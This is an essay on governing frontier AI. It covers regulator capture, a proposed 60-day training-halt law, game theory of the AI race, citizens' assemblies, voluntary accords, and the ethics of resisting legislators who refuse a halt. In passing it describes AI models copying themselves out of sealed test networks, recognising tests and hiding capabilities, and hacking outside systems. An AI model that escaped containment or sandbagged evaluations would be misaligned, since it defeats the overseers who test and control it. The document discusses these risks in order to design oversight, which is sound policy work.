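The same agency was much less firm in 2001, when its staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks. The owner objected, and the commission let the reactor run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The commission's inspector general concluded that the commission had been strongly influenced by a wish to save the owner money when it allowed the delay. In Japan, a parliamentary inquiry blamed the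 2011 Fukushima disaster partly on collusion among the plant's owner, the government and the regulator. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

Regulators can also be too cautious. In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved construction of new reactors for the first time since 1978. High costs and weak demand explain much of that gap, but critics also blame slow and expensive licensing. Officials get blamed for accidents but rarely for power stations that were never built. An AI regulator might similarly give too little weight to delays in medicines that AI could help develop.

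These cases suggest that an AI regulator should have no duty to promote the industry and shouldn't depend on it for money. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed that an industry-funded body test models before release, under federal oversight (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*). The oversight would help, but companies that paid the testers could threaten to stop paying. Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, would prefer a government agency with enough technical skill to examine how companies build and test their models. She would have it assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, because there is commercial pressure to finish pre-release tests quickly (Axios, *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*).

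Japan replaced its nuclear regulator the year after the Fukushima accident. Nobody could replace an AI regulator after human extinction, so the law has to make it hard for that regulator to hesitate as the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission did at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

### A law that permits a 60-day halt

Governments could act quickly under democratic control by deciding beforehand what evidence would justify a halt. For example, a legislature could pass a law that requires government evaluators to test every large model at fixed points during training and lets a regulator stop a run if the model crosses a published danger threshold.

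| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before any halt | The regulator publishes the threshold. A model might cross it, for instance, by copying itself out of a sealed test network in at least 5 of 100 trials |
| Day 0 | Evaluators report that a model has crossed the threshold |
| Day 1 | The regulator orders the developer to stop the run and lock up the partly trained model |
| Day 3 | The regulator publishes the score and its reasons, and gives all the evidence, including trade secrets, to a legislative committee |
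| Day 10 | A court hears the developer's objections, and cancels the order if the model didn't cross the threshold or the order goes further than the law allows |
| Day 60 | The order expires unless the legislature has voted to extend it |

The regulator couldn't issue a second order on the same evidence. Without that rule, an official could prolong a halt by replacing each expired order with a new one, much as Hindenburg replaced the decree that the Reichstag had cancelled.

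The expiry date matters because an emergency can be hard to end when the legislature has to vote to end it. Under the US National Emergencies Act, a president can renew an emergency every year without Congress's approval, and can veto a resolution to end it. In 2019 both chambers voted to end an emergency that Trump had declared over the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and Congress didn't have the two-thirds majority needed to override him. An emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than forty years later. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act is closer to the 60-day law, since emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them.

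The regulator could act within a day, or within hours if a model was already escaping. That would be slower than the order against Anthropic in June, when officials gave the company 90 minutes to take its models down, according to Axios. But those officials were improvising after Amazon had taken its concerns to the Treasury secretary. Detecting the danger would probably take longer than issuing the order. A model could become dangerous between two tests, or recognise a test and hide what it could do. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates leading models, says current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The advisers who want the two-year halt could therefore object that the regulator might act too late under the 60-day law. Setting the threshold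 at early warning signs would help, but it would also cause more false alarms.

In September a group of policy advocates asked Trump to publish the federal government's confidential framework for reviewing leading models (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Under the 60-day law, everyone would know the threshold in advance, but the regulator would have to keep the exact test questions secret, or developers could train models to pass them. The committee would see the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, although its members might need help to understand it. The court would have an easier job than the judge in the nonprofits' lawsuit, because it would only have to decide whether the regulator had followed the law, not whether AI was likely to kill everyone.

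**False alarms.** Suppose that developers start 40 large runs a year and that two of them would produce dangerous models. A test that catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones would cause 1.8 justified halts a year and 1.9 unnecessary ones. If the regulator halted a run only when two independent tests of this kind both flagged it, unnecessary halts would fall to about one every ten years, but the regulator would miss a dangerous model about every two and a half years instead of every five. If a missed model could kill everyone, the single test is the better choice despite two unnecessary halts a year, provided that legislators don't get tired of them and repeal the law.

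The regulator couldn't stop a laboratory abroad. A country probably wouldn't lose its lead because of a single 60-day halt, but it might after several in a row. The law could also push companies to train their models elsewhere. Legislators could apply the law to domestic companies wherever they put their data centres, and could require the government to warn other countries about the evaluators' findings.

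The legislators who rejected the two-year halt might well pass this law. Many of them presumably voted no because they thought the 10 per cent estimate was guesswork. If they are right that the models are safe, a law that stops a run only after a failed test should disrupt very little. Some people in the industry also want such a power to exist. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July asking Washington to help create international tools for slowing AI development, and Altman has said that the government should control those tools (Axios). Until legislators have refused a law like this, an official can't credibly claim that overriding them is necessary.

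### Is the AI race a stag hunt?

The 60-day law does not solve the problem that each country may refuse to slow down because it expects the others to race. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, say they think people misunderstand this problem. They describe two races, one between companies and one between the United States and China, and say American companies and officials use the second as their main excuse for not regulating the first.

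Landemore and Tang argue that the AI race is closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma many people think it is. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and the usual solution is an enforcer strong enough to punish anyone who races. The stag hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Several hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but it escapes if any of them leaves to catch a hare. They would all rather have the stag, so a hunter goes after a hare only if he expects someone else to leave.

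Some invented numbers show the difference. Higher numbers are better for the country that is choosing.

| What happens | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries slow down | 4 | 4 |
| This country races and its rival slows down | 3 | 5 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 2 |
| This country slows down and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

Let *q* be the probability that the rival slows down. In the stag hunt, slowing down is worth 4*q* on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*, so slowing down is better if *q* is more than two-thirds. A country that thinks its rival is only 50 per cent likely to slow down will race, but if it can watch its rival and become 80 per cent sure, it will slow down without anyone forcing it. In the prisoner's dilemma, slowing down is still worth 4*q*, but racing is worth 2 + 3*q*, which is more for every value of *q*. Watching the rival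 doesn't help, because a country gains by racing even if it is certain that the rival will slow down.

Landemore and Tang conclude that the race needs assurance more than coercion. Assurance requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, which would help with verification. But a rival has little reason to trust evaluators who were hired by the companies and use the companies' definitions of danger.

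Whether the race is a stag hunt depends on what each side believes about AI. A government that thinks the next models could kill everyone should prefer a shared slowdown to a lead, but one that thinks the danger is tiny may value the lead more, in which case it is in a prisoner's dilemma. We can't tell from public statements which game a government is in. Bessent rejects a pause because he thinks China wouldn't pause, and an official could say that in either game. Landemore and Tang's argument is strongest when governments already agree about the danger. Independent evidence might produce that agreement, which is another reason to want verification.

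### What could a citizens' assembly do?

Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Its members would have no lead in AI to protect. But they couldn't inspect data centres themselves, so they would depend on inspectors, whom both the American and Chinese governments would have to let in.

Ireland shows that an assembly can settle a question elected politicians have avoided. Ninety-nine citizens spent five weekends in 2016 and 2017 studying the country's constitutional ban on most abortions, and most voted for a much more liberal law. In May 2018, 66 per cent of voters voted in a referendum to remove the ban. But assemblies don't always predict what voters want. In 2024 Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments that had grown out of another assembly's work, though the government had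 changed some of the wording.

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate had less influence. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, made 149 proposals in 2020. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected some, and the government weakened others. The members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. In *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, a collection of essays on such experiments, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam similarly warn that people can take part enthusiastically online without influencing anything, unless institutions commit to using the results.

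Ireland's assembly had authority because parliament created it and voters made the final decision. No parliament or electorate could do the same for a global assembly, whose members would speak for billions of people who hadn't chosen them and couldn't dismiss them. *AI and Democratic Publics* argues more generally that research on AI and democracy relies too heavily on random selection and deliberation, and should study lasting democratic publics instead. An assembly disbands when its work is finished, whereas parties, unions and campaign groups can keep pressing a government that ignores them.

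Assemblies are also slow. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a proposed council of 100 citizens whose members would need a three-month briefing before they started work. A 60-day halt would be over by then. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore accepts that there may be no time for a full set of assemblies and proposes three stages:

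1. AI models would consult people all over the world and produce a draft statement within months of what AI should and shouldn't do.
2. People would discuss the draft with one another online.
3. National assemblies, and finally a global one, would approve, change or replace it.

The first stage is technically possible. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. But Claude users aren't a representative sample of humanity, and Landemore acknowledges that AI models can understate moral differences between societies and that the companies would control the models that summarised the answers. The final document would have no more legal force than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. She expects governments and companies that ignore it to damage their reputations and lose access to chips or shared research, though she admits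 that many signatories of the Universal Declaration violate it every day.

*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* proposes a more realistic role for assemblies. Ordinary people can judge how much risk a society should accept, but they aren't well placed to diagnose a technical failure quickly. They could set limits on emergency action in advance and review afterwards whether officials stayed within those limits. For example, an assembly could help choose the threshold in the 60-day law, because how much danger justifies a halt is partly a question of values. The legislature would then put the threshold into law, and the regulator could act on it without waiting for the assembly to meet.

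### The White House accord and the Manchester Compact

Governments have so far relied mostly on promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei signed it but said it was only a start.

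On 3 December the companies agreed to deadlines. By 31 December each must form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

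An elected president negotiated the accord, and the companies agreed to it, so nobody overrode a vote. But Congress didn't approve it, and it states no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). Wheeler objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies still decide how far their own oversight goes. Trump could pressure a company in other ways, as the June order showed, but that would mean more improvisation. The accord was quick to arrange largely because it took little power from the companies. It could still be useful if the auditors' findings gave Congress a basis for legislation.

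On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It has four aims: people should be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public should be confident that AI is used for good. The AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham hopes to reach agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and he will host that year's summit in Manchester in November. Barker thinks this timetable could change considerably (*What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, 2026).

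Burnham answers to Parliament, so he has a mandate to negotiate for Britain. He can't commit other countries, and the G20 has no court or inspectors to enforce its members' agreements. If the members turned the compact into a treaty, elected legislatures could ratify it and pass laws to enforce it at home. The treaty would have much better authorisation than the accord, but companies could train several new models before November 2027. Countries worried now would do better to pass their own 60-day laws while they negotiate.

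### When legislators know the danger and still refuse

None of these alternatives helps if the people with authority understand the danger and decide to do nothing. Suppose a model crosses the threshold and the regulator orders the run to stop. Further tests convince the sceptical advisers, and the legislators accept that the next models have a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and that a two-year halt would greatly reduce that risk. They let the order expire anyway, because they want economic growth before the next election.

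Defenders of the vote can no longer say that informed people disagree about the facts. They also can't say that a less demanding law might work, since the legislators have refused that too. Someone who knows about the danger has roughly four ways to respond.

An adviser who resigns takes no power from anyone and may draw attention to the danger. But researchers have already left leading AI companies over these risks, and the race has continued. Resigning also leaves the decision to people who worry less. It makes most sense for someone whose work would otherwise help the training runs go ahead.

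A mass refusal to work would be stronger, because a company can't easily replace hundreds of specialists. But workers may not have this leverage for long. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and a strike does less damage to a company that needs fewer people.

Telling the public what legislators knew would give voters a chance to remove them. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Voters can't punish a decision like that if they never hear of it. But disclosure can be illegal, and a careless leak could help someone build a dangerous model, so an official should normally go to a legislative committee or a court first. Disclosure can also work slowly. Daniel Ellsberg gave the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, to newspapers in 1971, and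 American troops stayed in Vietnam until 1973. And if legislators refused the halt openly, there may be nothing left to disclose.

Rawls described civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change a law or policy. Protesters might block the entrance to a data centre and wait for the police to arrest them. They would be trying to persuade the majority, which would remain free to refuse. If anything can justify breaking a trespass law, a 10 per cent chance of everyone's death probably does.

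An official who openly cut off a data centre's electricity for a day and then gave himself up would be a borderline case. He would be using the state's power, which protesters don't have, and coercing the developers instead of persuading anyone. But he would leave the legislature and the courts free to dismiss him, punish him and restore the electricity. If a model was about to escape, he would resemble a bystander who wrestles a detonator from a stranger, and many people would probably think he had done the right thing.

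**Seizure of power.** The same official couldn't impose a two-year halt in this way, because the legislature could dismiss him the next morning and let the training runs start again. To override this one vote and keep the halt in place, he would have to take over the government by stopping legislators from removing him and judges from ordering the electricity back on, and by persuading the police or the army to obey him instead of them.

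He would then risk the permanent tyranny that counted so heavily against expert rule in the expected-loss comparison, and he might also fail. A coup could start a civil war, or put in charge a general who wanted the most powerful AI for himself. Even a successful coup wouldn't stop laboratories abroad, and other governments might speed up their own programmes because they no longer trusted this one.

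If extinction were otherwise certain and a coup would certainly prevent it, it would be very hard to tell the official not to act. He has far less excuse when the risk is 10 per cent and he has no assurance that his coup would make anyone safer. Many countries would also be due to hold an election within the two years. He would have to cancel it or accept that voters might choose another legislature that wanted the training runs to go ahead.
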